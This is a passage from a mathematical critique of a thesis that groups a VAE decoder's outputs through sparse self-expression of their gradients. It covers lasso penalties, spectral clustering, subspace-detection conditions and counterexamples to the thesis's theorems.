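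Spectral clustering puts each output in exactly one group. To get overlapping groups, El Bouchattaoui keeps the affinity matrix and replaces the last step with a method that can put an output in several groups. One such method, symmetric nonnegative matrix factorisation, approximates $A$ by $HH^{\top}$, where $H$ has no negative entries and row $j$ of $H$ gives output $j$'s degree of membership in each group.

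However, the affinity matrix may not contain enough information for this. In the first block of the six-output decoder, output 3 belongs to two overlapping groups, while outputs 1 and 2 belong to one each. But all three pairwise affinities are 1, so no method that uses only $A$ could identify which output belongs to two groups.

The equation $g_1 = g_3 - g_2$ stays true if we replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $u = z_1+z_2$ and $w=z_2$. An invertible linear change of latents multiplies every gradient by the same matrix, which preserves all linear relations between them. The exact, unnormalised solution for $C$ is therefore the same before and after the change, even though the overlapping groups are different. Normalisation and the lasso depend on the gradients' lengths and angles, so they can lead to one grouping over the other, but those lengths and angles depend on the latents the model happens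 to use.

### The weight on accurate rebuilding

In the lasso version, the number $\lambda$ sets how much an error in rebuilding a gradient costs compared with using larger weights. (In El Bouchattaoui's definition $\lambda$ multiplies the error, as it does here, but a few lines later it multiplies $\|C\|_1$, so a large $\lambda$ would have the opposite effect.)

For output 1 of the six-output decoder, we can solve the problem by hand. If $\lambda$ is above 1.5, the weight on $g_3$ is $1 - 1/\lambda$ and the weight on $g_2$ is $-(1 - 3/(2\lambda))$. Both approach their exact values of $1$ and $-1$ as $\lambda$ grows. Between 0.5 and 1.5, only $g_3$ has a nonzero weight. At 0.5 or below, all the weights are zero, because any nonzero weight would cost more than it saves in error. The effect on the groups is as follows:

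| $\lambda$ | Affinity of outputs 1 and 2 | Affinity of outputs 1 and 3 | Laplacian eigenvalues | Groups by largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | all zero | no jump |
| 1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0.375, 0.375, 1.125, 1.125 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1.75, 1.75, 2.25, 2.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0, 0, 2.625, 2.625, 2.775, 2.775 | 2 |
| exact | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |

The row for $\lambda = 1$ shows that the eigengap rule can fail. The graph still has exactly two pieces and two zero eigenvalues, but the largest jump comes after the fourth eigenvalue, so the rule would split each block in two. In this example, the rule gives the right answer only when $\lambda$ is above 1.75.

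Making $\lambda$ as large as possible isn't safe either, because trained decoders have small derivatives where the ideal Jacobian has zeros. Suppose output 1 responds slightly to $z_3$, so its gradient is $(1, 0, 0.05, 0)$. The exact solution becomes $g_1 = g_3 - g_2 + 0.05\,g_4$, which links the two blocks. With $\lambda$ at 10 or below, the lasso leaves the 0.05 as error and the link disappears. For this decoder, values between about 1.75 and 10 therefore give the right number of groups with no false links. One false link this weak does little harm, since spectral clustering tolerates a few weak links between groups, but a trained network would have many.

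More generally, output $j$ has no links when $2\lambda\,|g_k^{\top} g_j| \le 1$ for every other output $k$. Without normalisation, outputs with short gradients would be the first to lose their links, which is another reason to normalise. Elhamifar and Vidal use a similar bound to set the weight. They find the value at or below which at least one point is certain to have no links, then multiply it by a constant greater than one. For the videos they used a constant of 800, which favours nearly exact rebuilding.

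### Sparse links and broken groups

The $\ell_1$ norm is good at avoiding links between groups, but it can leave too few links within them. If 300 products have gradients in the same plane, two other gradients are enough to rebuild each one, so the solution can leave out the remaining 297. Zhang, You and colleagues point out in *Learning a Self-Expressive Network for Subspace Clustering* that the resulting graph may be so poorly connected that clustering splits a true group into several.

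Near-identical products make this worse, and a builders' merchant has many of them. El Bouchattaoui mentions plasterboards that differ only in size or brand. Suppose each output in the first block has an exact copy, so the block has two tiles, two taps and two sealants. Rebuilding one tile's gradient from the other tile, with a weight of 1, gives the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, since the alternative, sealant minus tap, has a norm of 2. The same is true of the taps and the sealants. All six products belong to one shared-parent group, but the graph consists of three separate pairs.

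Elhamifar and Vidal cite a proof that subspaces of two or three dimensions don't break up like this, though it can only apply when there are no exact copies. A subspace of four or more dimensions can split even without copies if its points are arranged unusually. Near-copies in a plane stay connected, but weakly. If all gradients have length one and the two in each pair are five degrees apart, the affinity is above 0.9 within a pair and about 0.1 on the links between pairs, so the eigengap rule would still find three groups.

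Other penalties on $C$ spread the weight more widely. Least-squares subspace clustering minimises the sum of the squared weights. The elastic net uses a mixture,

$$\sum_{i \neq j} \Big(\beta\,|c_{ij}| + \tfrac{1-\beta}{2}\,c_{ij}^2\Big),$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Low-rank methods minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of $C$ and a convex substitute for its rank. They don't need the zero diagonal, because the identity matrix has the highest possible rank and the penalty already rules it out. If we require exact rebuilding, the six paired products have these affinities:

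| Penalty | Affinity with its own copy | Affinity with each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Elastic net, $\beta = 1/4$ | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Least squares | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Low rank | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Every penalty except the $\ell_1$ norm joins the six products into one connected group, though the elastic net does so only if $\beta$ is below one half. When $\beta$ is above one half, the elastic net gives the same three pairs as the $\ell_1$ norm.

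Denser links carry a greater risk of false ones. Zhang and colleagues note that the low-rank and least-squares penalties keep links within the right subspaces when the subspaces are independent, meaning that none overlaps with the span of the rest. Guarantees for the $\ell_1$ norm also cover subspaces that intersect, provided they are far enough apart and each contains well-spread points. Zhang and colleagues prefer the elastic net because it has similar guarantees and gives denser links. *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering* (2016) analyses the balance between dense and correct links geometrically and gives an algorithm that reaches the optimal solution in a finite number of steps.

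Elhamifar and Vidal suggest another remedy, a small penalty that encourages all the points to use the same few others. If many products in a group rebuild their gradients from the same two or three, those few keep the group connected. The penalty has to be small because in one of their examples, with three lines in a plane, a large one joins all three into a single group.

Different shared-parent groups depend on different latents, so if the zeros in the Jacobian are exact, the groups' gradients lie in perpendicular subspaces. Perpendicular subspaces are always independent, so all four penalties avoid false links between these groups. This weakens the case for the $\ell_1$ norm, whose wider guarantees matter only when the zeros are approximate or the groups overlap. El Bouchattaoui lists the other penalties but uses the $\ell_1$ norm.

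Whether the three pairs are a mistake depends on the definition of a group. The six gradients lie in one plane and also on three lines within that plane, and both descriptions are a valid union of subspaces. The pairs are wrong under the shared-parent rule but right if a group means outputs with exactly the same latent parents, which is how El Bouchattaoui describes groups at one point.

### Grouping outputs instead of inputs

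Several other methods apply self-expression to neural networks, but they group different things:

| Work | Each vector represents | A group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Elhamifar and Vidal | The path of one tracked point, or one photograph of a face | Points on one object, or photographs of one person |
| Saini and colleagues | A layer's activations for one image | Images |
| Vielhaben and colleagues | A layer's activations at one location in an image | Locations in images |
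| Ji and colleagues | The encoder's latent vector for one image | Images |
| El Bouchattaoui | The derivatives of one output with respect to the latents | Outputs |

Saini, Devineni and Papalexakis (2021), in *Subspace Clustering Based Analysis of Neural Networks*, run many images through a trained image classifier, record one layer's activations and apply sparse subspace clustering to them, which produces a graph that links images to each other. In deeper layers, more of the links join images of the same class, and the network's predicted class for an image tends to be the class with the most weight among its neighbours. For the builders' merchant, the equivalent would be a graph of customers, which could show that the network treats two roofing firms alike but not which products respond to the roofing latent.

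*Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) also clusters activations, but with a separate vector for each location in an image. It uses the elastic net and treats each group's subspace as a concept the network has learned. For pictures of basketball, the groups corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor and walls of the gym. With single directions from principal component analysis instead of subspaces, the concepts were less clear and none corresponded to the ball. This supports describing a network's internal structure with subspaces of more than one dimension. The experiments fixed the number of concepts at five, so they don't test the eigengap rule.

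Deep subspace clustering also trains the network to make its latent vectors easier to cluster. In *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2017) insert a layer between an encoder and a decoder. This layer's weights are the coefficient matrix $C$, and it replaces each image's latent vector with a combination of the other images' vectors. Training adjusts $C$ and the rest of the network together, so that images whose raw pixels don't lie in linear subspaces have latent vectors that nearly do.

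The matrix in this method has a row and a column for each image. For 2,432 photographs of faces, the matrix had about 5.9 million weights, while the encoder and decoder together had about 15,000. The size of $C$ in El Bouchattaoui's method depends on the number of outputs, so a catalogue of 5,000 products needs 25 million weights regardless of the number of customers. Zhang and colleagues avoided storing such a matrix by training a network that computes the weight for any pair of vectors, which let them cluster datasets of more than 70,000 images.

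El Bouchattaoui's penalty and the one in Ji and colleagues' deep subspace clustering both change the network during training. Ji and colleagues' penalty acts on the latent vectors and moves the images into subspaces, whereas El Bouchattaoui's acts on the decoder's derivatives and does not directly restrict where the customers lie in the latent space.

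## What it means to use one set of coefficients everywhere

The six-output decoder is linear, so its Jacobian is the same at every latent point, and coefficients that work at one point work at all the others. A nonlinear decoder has a different Jacobian at each point. El Bouchattaoui nevertheless fits a single coefficient matrix $C$ and requires

$$\nabla f_j(z) = \sum_{k \neq j} C_{kj}\, \nabla f_k(z)$$

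for almost every latent value $z$. This is a strong condition, because it restricts the outputs themselves as well as their gradients.

### From gradients back to outputs

Take the difference between output $j$ and the same weighted sum of the other outputs, and call it the residual:

$$r_j(z) = f_j(z) - \sum_{k\neq j} C_{kj} f_k(z).$$

The weights don't depend on $z$, so the gradient of $r_j$ is $\nabla f_j - \sum_k C_{kj}\nabla f_k$, which the condition sets to zero. A function whose gradient is zero throughout a connected region is constant there. Hence

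$$f_j(z) = \sum_{k\neq j} C_{kj} f_k(z) + b_j$$

for some constant $b_j$. Differentiating this equation gives the condition back, so the two are equivalent. The region does have to be connected. If the latent values formed two separate regions with nothing in between, $b_j$ could differ from one to the other.

An exact constant $C$ exists only if every output is a fixed weighted sum of other outputs, plus a constant. Suppose tile sales rise in proportion to roofing work, while ladder sales level off because a firm needs only so many ladders. Both depend on roofing work alone, but ladder sales are not a multiple of tile sales plus a constant, so no single coefficient can turn one gradient into the other everywhere.

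The decoder can still be nonlinear. The outputs $z_1^3$, $e^{z_2}$ and $z_1^3+e^{z_2}$ meet the condition, since the third is always the sum of the first two. A common network design, in which the last layer is linear and has fewer hidden units than outputs, guarantees relations of this kind. With 100 hidden units and 5,000 outputs, every output is a weighted sum of the same 100 functions, plus a constant. Barring coincidences, the gradients of any 100 other outputs are then enough to rebuild an output's gradient everywhere with one set of coefficients. At a single point, with ten latents, ten gradients are enough. A decoder for counts often applies an exponential after the last layer, which removes the guarantee.

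### The same parent but no link

El Bouchattaoui's theory of when the groups are correct also uses a weaker assumption, that the gradients of all outputs in a group stay in one subspace at every latent point, though they can vary within it as $z$ changes. A constant $C$ further requires the linear relations among these gradients to stay the same for every $z$.

Two outputs are enough to show the difference. Let $f_1 = z_1$ and $f_2 = z_1^2$. Their derivatives with respect to $z_1$ are $1$ and $2z_1$, and all their other derivatives are zero, so both gradients lie on the same line at every point. The second gradient is $2z_1$ times the first, which means that the right coefficient changes with $z_1$. The best constant coefficient $c$ minimises

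$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2z_1 - c)^2\big],$$

and the minimum is at $c = \mathbb{E}[2z_1]$. If $z_1$ is symmetric about zero, this is zero. The best coefficient for rebuilding the first gradient from the second is $\mathbb{E}[2z_1]/\mathbb{E}[4z_1^2]$, which is also zero. The two outputs have exactly the same single parent, yet their affinity is zero. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on accurate rebuilding, would not help, because zero is the best coefficient even without a penalty on its size.

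The symmetry about zero matters because, if $z_1$ had a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, the best coefficient would be 4, and it would remove 80% of the squared error. But a VAE usually assumes that its latents follow a standard normal distribution, which is symmetric about zero.

The seven-output decoder that Moran and colleagues used to test the sparse VAE shows the same effect on a larger scale. With independent standard normal latents, the expected dot product of two outputs' gradients is zero unless both outputs are in $\{z_1, 2z_1\}$ or both are in $\{4z_2, 5z_2, 6\sin z_2\}$. The method would leave $3z_1^2$ and $7z_1z_2$ with no links, although the shared-parent rule puts all seven outputs in one group.

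A constant $C$ can miss true links, but it doesn't create false ones between different shared-parent groups if the zeros in the Jacobian are exact, because the gradients of these groups are then perpendicular at every point.

In an informal account of the method, El Bouchattaoui claims that if the gradients of two outputs are collinear almost everywhere, one output must be a constant multiple of the other plus a constant. This is true only if the ratio of the two gradients is the same at every point. The outputs $z_1$ and $z_1^2$ are a counterexample, because their gradients are collinear but the ratio changes with $z_1$. El Bouchattaoui uses the claim to present self-expression as a generalisation of anchor features. This works for anchors as Moran and colleagues define them, because two anchors for the same latent respond through the same function and so have equal gradients. It does not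 work for the formula in the thesis, which lets the two anchors respond through different functions.

The assumption that every gradient has length one can be read in two ways. One reading is that the decoder's own gradients have length one everywhere, which forces the decoder to be linear. With one latent, the slope is always $1$ or $-1$, and the slope of a smooth function can't jump between them. The same holds with several latents if the function is smooth on the whole latent space. (The distance from a fixed point has a gradient of length one everywhere else, but it has a kink at the point itself.) On this reading, a constant $C$ adds no further restriction, but the theory covers only linear decoders.

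The other reading is to compute the gradients first and then rescale them. The rescaled vectors are generally no longer the gradients of any outputs, so the derivation above doesn't apply to them. This can help link features. For example, the derivatives of $z_1$ and $z_1^3$ are $1$ and $3z_1^2$. Rescaling makes both $1$ except at $z_1 = 0$, so a constant coefficient of $1$ links them. Tiles and ladders would be linked in the same way. But the rescaled derivative of $z_1^2$ is $-1$ for negative $z_1$ and $1$ for positive $z_1$, and its average is still zero.

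### Coefficients that vary with the latents

El Bouchattaoui acknowledges that the best coefficients may depend on the latent values and suggests, as future work, replacing $C$ with a matrix $C(z)$ that varies smoothly. For $z_1$ and $z_1^2$, the coefficient could then be $2z_1$, which is exact at every point. El Bouchattaoui notes that this change would make the model more complex and create new problems of identifiability.

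Statisticians already fit models of this kind. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) trains a neural network that takes a context as input and returns the coefficients of a sparse linear model. A final step shrinks the coefficients and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The limit on their $\ell_1$ norm applies to the average over the dataset, so some contexts can have more nonzero coefficients than others. The ordinary lasso is the special case in which the coefficients are constant. In a model of Beijing property prices with location as the context, having a lift made no difference to the price in the inner city, where older buildings tend not to have one. A higher floor lowered the price there but was mostly irrelevant further out.

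For a decoder, the context would be the latent point, and the linear model would rebuild one gradient from the others. Thompson and colleagues find that training time grows linearly with the number of coefficients, but a decoder with 5,000 outputs needs about 25 million coefficients at every latent point. If the last hidden layer of the network that produces them had 100 units, its output layer would need 2.5 billion weights. Fitting a constant $C$ to a fixed decoder is a convex problem, whereas training this network is not. Thompson and colleagues get better results by training a sequence of models with different limits on the norm, starting each from the previous one.

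Identifiability is the more basic problem. With ten latents, almost any ten gradients can rebuild any other gradient at a given point, so an unrestricted $C(z)$ can fit practically every decoder exactly, whether or not it has groups. Only the preference for sparse and smooth coefficients would then favour one solution over another. Smooth coefficients do not always exist. For example, rebuilding the gradient of $z_1$ from that of $z_1^2$ takes a coefficient of $1/(2z_1)$, which grows without limit as $z_1$ approaches zero.

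An analyst would also have to combine the matrices from different points into one affinity matrix, and El Bouchattaoui doesn't say how. Averaging the coefficients would lose the link again, because $2z_1$ averages to zero. Averaging their absolute values would keep it, because $|2z_1|$ averages about 1.6 for a standard normal $z_1$.

*MOSAIC* (2026) avoids varying Jacobians by restricting the decoder to be additive, so that each output is a sum of separate functions of the individual latents. The influence of a latent on an output is the absolute difference between that latent's contributions at $+1$ and $-1$, a single number that doesn't depend on where one evaluates the Jacobian. However, an additive decoder can't represent interactions such as $7z_1z_2$. The measure also misses $z_1^2$, as a constant $C$ does, because $z_1^2$ has the same value at $+1$ and $-1$ and so gives an influence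 of zero.

### The penalised loss and ordinary regression

In practice nobody expects the rebuilding to be exact, and El Bouchattaoui trains with the penalised version. For output $j$, the error term is

$$\ell_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla f_j(z) - \sum_{k \ne j} C_{kj}\nabla f_k(z)\big\|^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla r_j(z)\|^2\big].$$

This is the expected squared gradient of the residual. Ordinary regression of output $j$ on the other outputs, with an intercept, minimises the variance of the same residual. Both methods fit the same kind of weights and differ only in how they measure the error.

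For a linear decoder, $\nabla r_j$ is a constant vector. If the latents are uncorrelated and have variance one, the variance of $r_j$ is the squared length of that vector, so the two errors are equal. The penalised method is then a lasso regression of each output on all the others. For the six-output decoder in the last section, the covariance matrix of the outputs is enough to compute every coefficient, without any derivatives.

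Statisticians use this regression to find which variables in a large set are directly related. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* calls this method neighbourhood selection and finds it reasonably accurate for graphs with several thousand nodes and only a few hundred observations, although the choice of penalty is crucial. A catalogue of 5,000 products would give a graph of about that size.

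The decoder is still useful here because its outputs are free of noise. If two products both have expected sales of $z_1$, regressing one decoder output on the other gives a coefficient of 1, while regressing one recorded count on the other gives 0.5 if each count has independent noise of variance one.

For nonlinear decoders with independent standard normal latents, the two errors are related by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality:

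$$\operatorname{Var}(r_j) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla r_j\|^2\big] = \ell_j.$$

*Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) points out that the bound is the same for any number of variables, so it doesn't weaken as a decoder gains latents. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that it extends to Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is limited. This matters because many networks have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist.

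If the Jacobian loss for an output is 0.01, a fixed weighted sum of the other outputs predicts that output with a residual variance of at most 0.01. But a small residual variance does not guarantee a small Jacobian loss. For example, a residual of $0.1\sin(100z_1)$ has a variance of about 0.005, but its expected squared gradient is about 50.

With standard normal latents, any residual with finite $\ell_j$ splits into uncorrelated polynomial parts of degree one, two, three and so on. Its variance is the sum of the variances of these parts, and the Jacobian loss is the same sum with the variance of the degree-$n$ part multiplied by $n$. For example, $z_1^2$ has a variance of 2 and an expected squared gradient of 4. The Jacobian loss is therefore a regression loss that penalises higher-degree errors more heavily than linear ones.

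### When the Jacobian adds information

Regression and the Jacobian loss can give different results when the latents are correlated, because regression then links outputs that share no parent and the Jacobian loss doesn't. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) gives a bound on the difference: the residual variance can be up to the Jacobian loss times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. For two latents with variance one and a correlation of 0.8, that eigenvalue is 1.8.

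With independent standard normal latents, the Jacobian can improve on regression only if the outputs are nonlinear, and even then it doesn't always. In each row of this table, both outputs depend on the single latent $z$, so a good method should link them. With only two outputs and a large enough $\lambda$, regression links them if their covariance is nonzero, and the Jacobian method links them if the expected product of their derivatives is nonzero.

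| Outputs | Covariance | Expected product of derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ and $2z$ | 2 | 2 |
| $z$ and $z^3$ | 3 | 3 |
| $z$ and $z^2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $z + z^2/\sqrt2$ and $z - z^2/\sqrt2$ | 0 | −1 |
| $z + z^2/2$ and $z - z^2/2$ | 1/2 | 0 |

The two numbers are always equal if either output is linear, so the derivatives add no information in the first three rows. Both methods miss the link between $z$ and $z^2$. Only the Jacobian method finds the link in the fourth row, and only regression finds it in the fifth.

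The Jacobian shows that $z^2$ depends on $z$, since the derivative $2z$ is nonzero everywhere except at $z = 0$. Fitting one coefficient to all the points loses this information. A method that used the absolute values of the derivatives would find the dependence in every row.

### Exact rebuilding and the equivalence theorem

El Bouchattaoui's thesis uses two versions of the problem. The constrained version minimises the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients subject to $\ell_j \le t$, where the tolerance $t$ is 0 for exact rebuilding. The penalised version minimises the same norm plus $\lambda \ell_j$. The guarantees for disjoint groups apply to exact rebuilding, but training uses the penalised version, so El Bouchattaoui needs a result that connects the two versions.

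The thesis's equivalence theorem is meant to be that result. It assumes that the expected Gram matrix of the Jacobian,

$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[J(z)^{\top} J(z)\big],$$

is positive definite, meaning that $v^{\top} G v > 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. It then says that for any tolerance $t \ge 0$ there is a unique finite $\lambda$ for which the two versions have the same solutions.

This assumption is incompatible with exact rebuilding. If $J(z) = J(z)C$ for almost every $z$, then $J(z)(I - C) = 0$, and multiplying by $J(z)^{\top}$ and averaging gives

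$$G\,(I - C) = 0.$$

The diagonal of $C$ is zero, so the diagonal of $I - C$ is all ones and every column of $I - C$ is nonzero. If self-expression is exact, $G$ sends each of these columns to zero, so $G$ can't be positive definite. Yet the proof starts from a positive definite $G$ and later assumes exact self-expression to set the smallest possible loss to zero.

The assumption also excludes many ordinary decoders. For a linear decoder, the rank of $G$ is at most the number of latents, so $G$ is never positive definite when there are more outputs than latents. In the six-output decoder, $G$ has rank four. If a network's last layer is linear and maps 100 units to 5,000 outputs, $G$ has rank at most 100. A decoder with outputs $z_1$ and $z_1^2$, where $z_1$ is standard normal, does have a positive definite $G$, with 1 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But the smallest possible loss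 for its second output is 4, so the constrained problem with a tolerance of 3 has no solution for any $\lambda$ to match.

A narrower version of the theorem holds even when $G$ is not positive definite. Suppose $t$ is strictly between the smallest achievable loss and $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_j\|^2$, the loss when all the coefficients are zero. Some coefficients then have a loss below $t$, so standard convex duality applies. The two problems therefore have the same solutions for exactly one $\lambda$. If $t$ is at or above $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f_j\|^2$, the constrained solution is all zeros, and a range of $\lambda$ values gives it.

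If $G$ is not positive definite, there may be several solutions. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) proves that a lasso has only one solution if its columns are in general position, which is possible even with far more columns than rows. General position requires, among other things, that no plane through the origin contains more than three of the columns (if there are at least three rows). For a linear decoder the columns are the gradients, so a group of four outputs in one plane breaks the condition. The method is meant to find groups like this, so general position can't be the reason its solutions are unique.

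The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *On the Distribution, Model Selection Properties and Uniqueness of the Lasso Estimator* (2017) gives an exact criterion and an example with two identical columns in which every lasso solution is still unique. The identical columns are short compared with the others, so their lasso coefficients are always zero. This can't happen when all gradients have length one. If three plasterboards have the same gradient, the lasso can rebuild one from either of the other two, or from any mixture of them, with the same penalty.

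The penalised version approaches exact rebuilding as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it at any finite $\lambda$, because the penalty uses the squared error. Shrinking an exact solution's coefficients by a small fraction $s$ reduces the $\ell_1$ norm in proportion to $s$ but increases the squared error only in proportion to $s^2$, so some shrinkage always lowers the objective. This is why the weight of $1 - 1/\lambda$ in the six-output decoder never reaches 1. El Bouchattaoui is therefore mistaken in citing a theorem on exact penalties to claim that every sufficiently large $\lambda$ gives the exact solution. If the penalty used the square root of $\ell_j$ instead, a large enough finite $\lambda$ would give the exact solution.

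The shrinkage may not matter much for finding groups, since it can weaken the right links without removing them. But a single $\lambda$ allows different errors for different outputs. In the six-output decoder at $\lambda = 3$, the squared error is about 0.14 for output 1 and 0.06 for output 3. El Bouchattaoui proposes using the largest $\lambda$ that any output needs. With approximate rebuilding, this makes most outputs more accurate than their tolerances require, and the extra accuracy can add weak links that a smaller $\lambda$ would leave out.

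## When the recovered groups are guaranteed to be right

To recover the shared-parent groups, the method needs coefficients that never link outputs from different groups, and it needs enough links within each group to connect all its members. The first requirement is called subspace detection. Proven theorems give conditions that guarantee it, and exact shared-parent groups meet the simplest of these conditions. The second requirement can fail even when the first is met. El Bouchattaoui's thesis states two more theorems, one for disjoint groups and one for overlapping groups, but neither proof works.

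### Independent groups

Elhamifar and Vidal proved that independent subspaces, none of which overlaps with the span of the rest, always have the subspace detection property.

If the groups' subspaces are independent, the solution with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm rebuilds each gradient $g$ using only gradients from $g$'s own group. Suppose a solution also uses gradients from other groups. When all the terms from $g$'s own group, including $g$, are moved to one side of the equation, that side lies in the group's subspace and the other side lies in the span of the other subspaces. Because the subspaces are independent, only the zero vector lies in both, so the terms from other groups sum to zero. Removing them keeps the equation true and lowers the $\ell_1$ norm, so the solution that used them did not have the smallest norm.

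Exact shared-parent groups have perpendicular, and therefore independent, subspaces. As a result, the method creates no false links between them wherever every gradient is a combination of the others. This is also true when $C$ is constant, and it requires no assumptions about the distribution of the latents, the smoothness of the decoder or the number of outputs.

### Spread within a group and angles between groups

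The argument breaks down when the subspaces are not independent. Here is a decoder with three latents and six outputs, whose gradients all have length one:

| Group A | Group B |
|---|---|
| $f_1 = \cos 5^\circ\, z_1 + \sin 5^\circ\, z_2$ | $f_4 = (z_2+z_3)/\sqrt2$ |
| $f_2 = \cos 5^\circ\, z_1 - \sin 5^\circ\, z_2$ | $f_5 = (z_2-z_3)/\sqrt2$ |
| $f_3 = z_2$ | $f_6 = z_3$ |

The gradients in group A lie in the plane of $z_1$ and $z_2$, and those in group B lie in the plane of $z_2$ and $z_3$. To rebuild the gradient of $f_3$ within group A, we have to subtract $f_2$ from $f_1$ and magnify the small difference, which takes an $\ell_1$ norm of about 11.5. Using $f_4$ and $f_5$ instead takes a norm of only 1.41, so the method links $f_3$ to the wrong group. (The direction of $z_2$ lies in both planes, but tilting $f_3$ slightly towards $z_1$ barely changes these numbers.)

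*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) gives a condition that excludes such cases. The condition compares the in-radius with the incoherence.

The in-radius measures how well a group's gradients are spread out. To rebuild one gradient, we consider the smallest convex shape that contains the group's other gradients and their negatives. The in-radius is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside this shape, within the group's own subspace. For $f_3$ it is only 0.087, because $f_1$ and $f_2$ point in almost the same direction. In the six-output decoder from earlier sections, with normalised gradients, the smallest in-radius is 0.38.

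To define incoherence, we need the dual of the $\ell_1$ problem. For a gradient $g$, find the vector $q$ in the group's subspace that solves

$$\max_q\ g^{\top}q \quad\text{subject to}\quad |h^{\top}q| \le 1 \ \text{ for every other gradient } h \text{ in the group.}$$

The maximum equals the smallest $\ell_1$ norm of any coefficients that write $g$ as a linear combination of the other gradients in the group. If several vectors attain the maximum, $q$ is the shortest of them. The dual direction of $g$ is $q$ scaled to length one. The incoherence $\mu$ of a group is the largest absolute dot product between any of its dual directions and any gradient from outside the group.

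Soltanolkotabi and Candés prove that there are no false links if, for every group, the incoherence is below the smallest in-radius $r$. The reason is that $q$ has length at most $1/r$, so every outside gradient $x$ satisfies $|x^{\top}q| \le \mu/r < 1$. If $g = \sum_k c_k x_k$ gives any weight to an outside gradient, then

$$g^{\top}q = \sum_k c_k\, x_k^{\top}q < \sum_k |c_k|.$$

The left side is the penalty for staying within the group, so going outside always has a larger penalty. In the decoder above, the dual direction of $f_3$ is the $z_2$ direction. Its dot product with the gradient of $f_4$ is 0.71, far above 0.087, so the condition fails. For perpendicular groups, the incoherence is zero, and the condition holds whenever the other gradients in each group still span its subspace.

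Checking this condition is NP-hard in general, although Soltanolkotabi and Candés also give a slightly weaker sufficient condition that can be checked efficiently. Conditions based on the angles between subspaces are easier to interpret. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest one left among directions perpendicular to those already used. The affinity between two subspaces combines these angles $\theta_i$ in one number,

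$$\operatorname{aff}(S_k, S_m) = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta_1 + \cos^2\theta_2 + \cdots}.$$

Subspace affinity is zero for perpendicular subspaces and $\sqrt d$ for two identical subspaces of dimension $d$. The planes of groups A and B have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees, so their affinity is 1, compared with a maximum of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Subspace affinity is different from the affinity matrix, which holds link strengths between outputs.

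An earlier condition by Elhamifar and Vidal used only the smallest principal angle, so it could never hold for subspaces that share a direction. Soltanolkotabi and Candès show that even these subspaces probably produce no false links if the vectors are spread uniformly at random within each subspace and the affinity is below its maximum by a logarithmic factor. In one experiment, they drew 200 random vectors from each of two ten-dimensional subspaces. There were no false links when the subspaces shared up to three dimensions, and spectral clustering still made no errors when they shared six.

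The recovered groups can therefore be right despite a few false links. But random vectors are a favourable case because they are usually well spread out. The gradients of a trained decoder may be bunched together like those of $f_1$ and $f_2$, especially if many products are near-copies of each other.

### Correct links but wrong groups

The groups can be wrong even when there are no false links. The simplest example is the duplicated products from the section on self-expression, with outputs $z_1, z_1, z_2, z_2, z_1+z_2, z_1+z_2$. Self-expression reconstructs each gradient from its duplicate alone, so one shared-parent group splits into three pairs.

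This contradicts Proposition 5.1 in El Bouchattaoui's thesis, under which spectral clustering recovers the true groups with high probability if the subspaces are far enough apart. We can test this by adding a second group of twins that depends on $z_3$ and $z_4$ in the same way. The two groups are perpendicular, so they are as far apart as possible. The Laplacian of the graph has the eigenvalue 0 six times and the eigenvalue 2 six times, so the eigengap rule returns six groups instead of two. Even if the number of groups is fixed at two, the six zero eigenvalues are tied, so the choice of two eigenvectors is arbitrary and the final groups depend on the solver.

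For gradients of length one, copying a twin has a penalty of 1, and any combination of gradients in other directions has a larger penalty. A group with thousands of twin pairs pointing in different directions therefore breaks up in the same way every time, so this failure is not one of the rare exceptions that "with high probability" allows.

The mistake is in the proof, where El Bouchattaoui asserts that two outputs have a nonzero coefficient exactly when they share a latent parent. This is false in both directions. In the twin example, $z_1$ and $z_1+z_2$ share a parent, but their coefficient is zero. In the original six-output decoder, $z_1$ and $z_2$ have a nonzero coefficient even though they share no parent.

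Subspace clustering researchers call this the graph connectivity problem. According to *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016), Nasihatkon and Hartley proved the earlier result in 2011, that subspaces of two or three dimensions stay connected if there are no exact copies. The 2016 paper also shows that gaps between the vectors in one subspace can leave the graph almost disconnected, as happens with near-copies.

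*Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2020) measures connectivity with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, computed for each true group and then averaged. The eigenvalue is 0 for the twins, whose graph is disconnected, and 1.5 for each block of the original six-output decoder. Computing this average requires knowing the true groups, so it is useful for simulations but not for an unlabelled catalogue.

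Wang, Wang and Singh (2015) prove in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering* that a simple step after the $\ell_1$ problem can repair a broken graph and give correct clusters, even with noise and in more than three dimensions. One assumption they consider is general position, which twins violate because two gradients in the same direction span only a line.

### The theorem for disjoint groups

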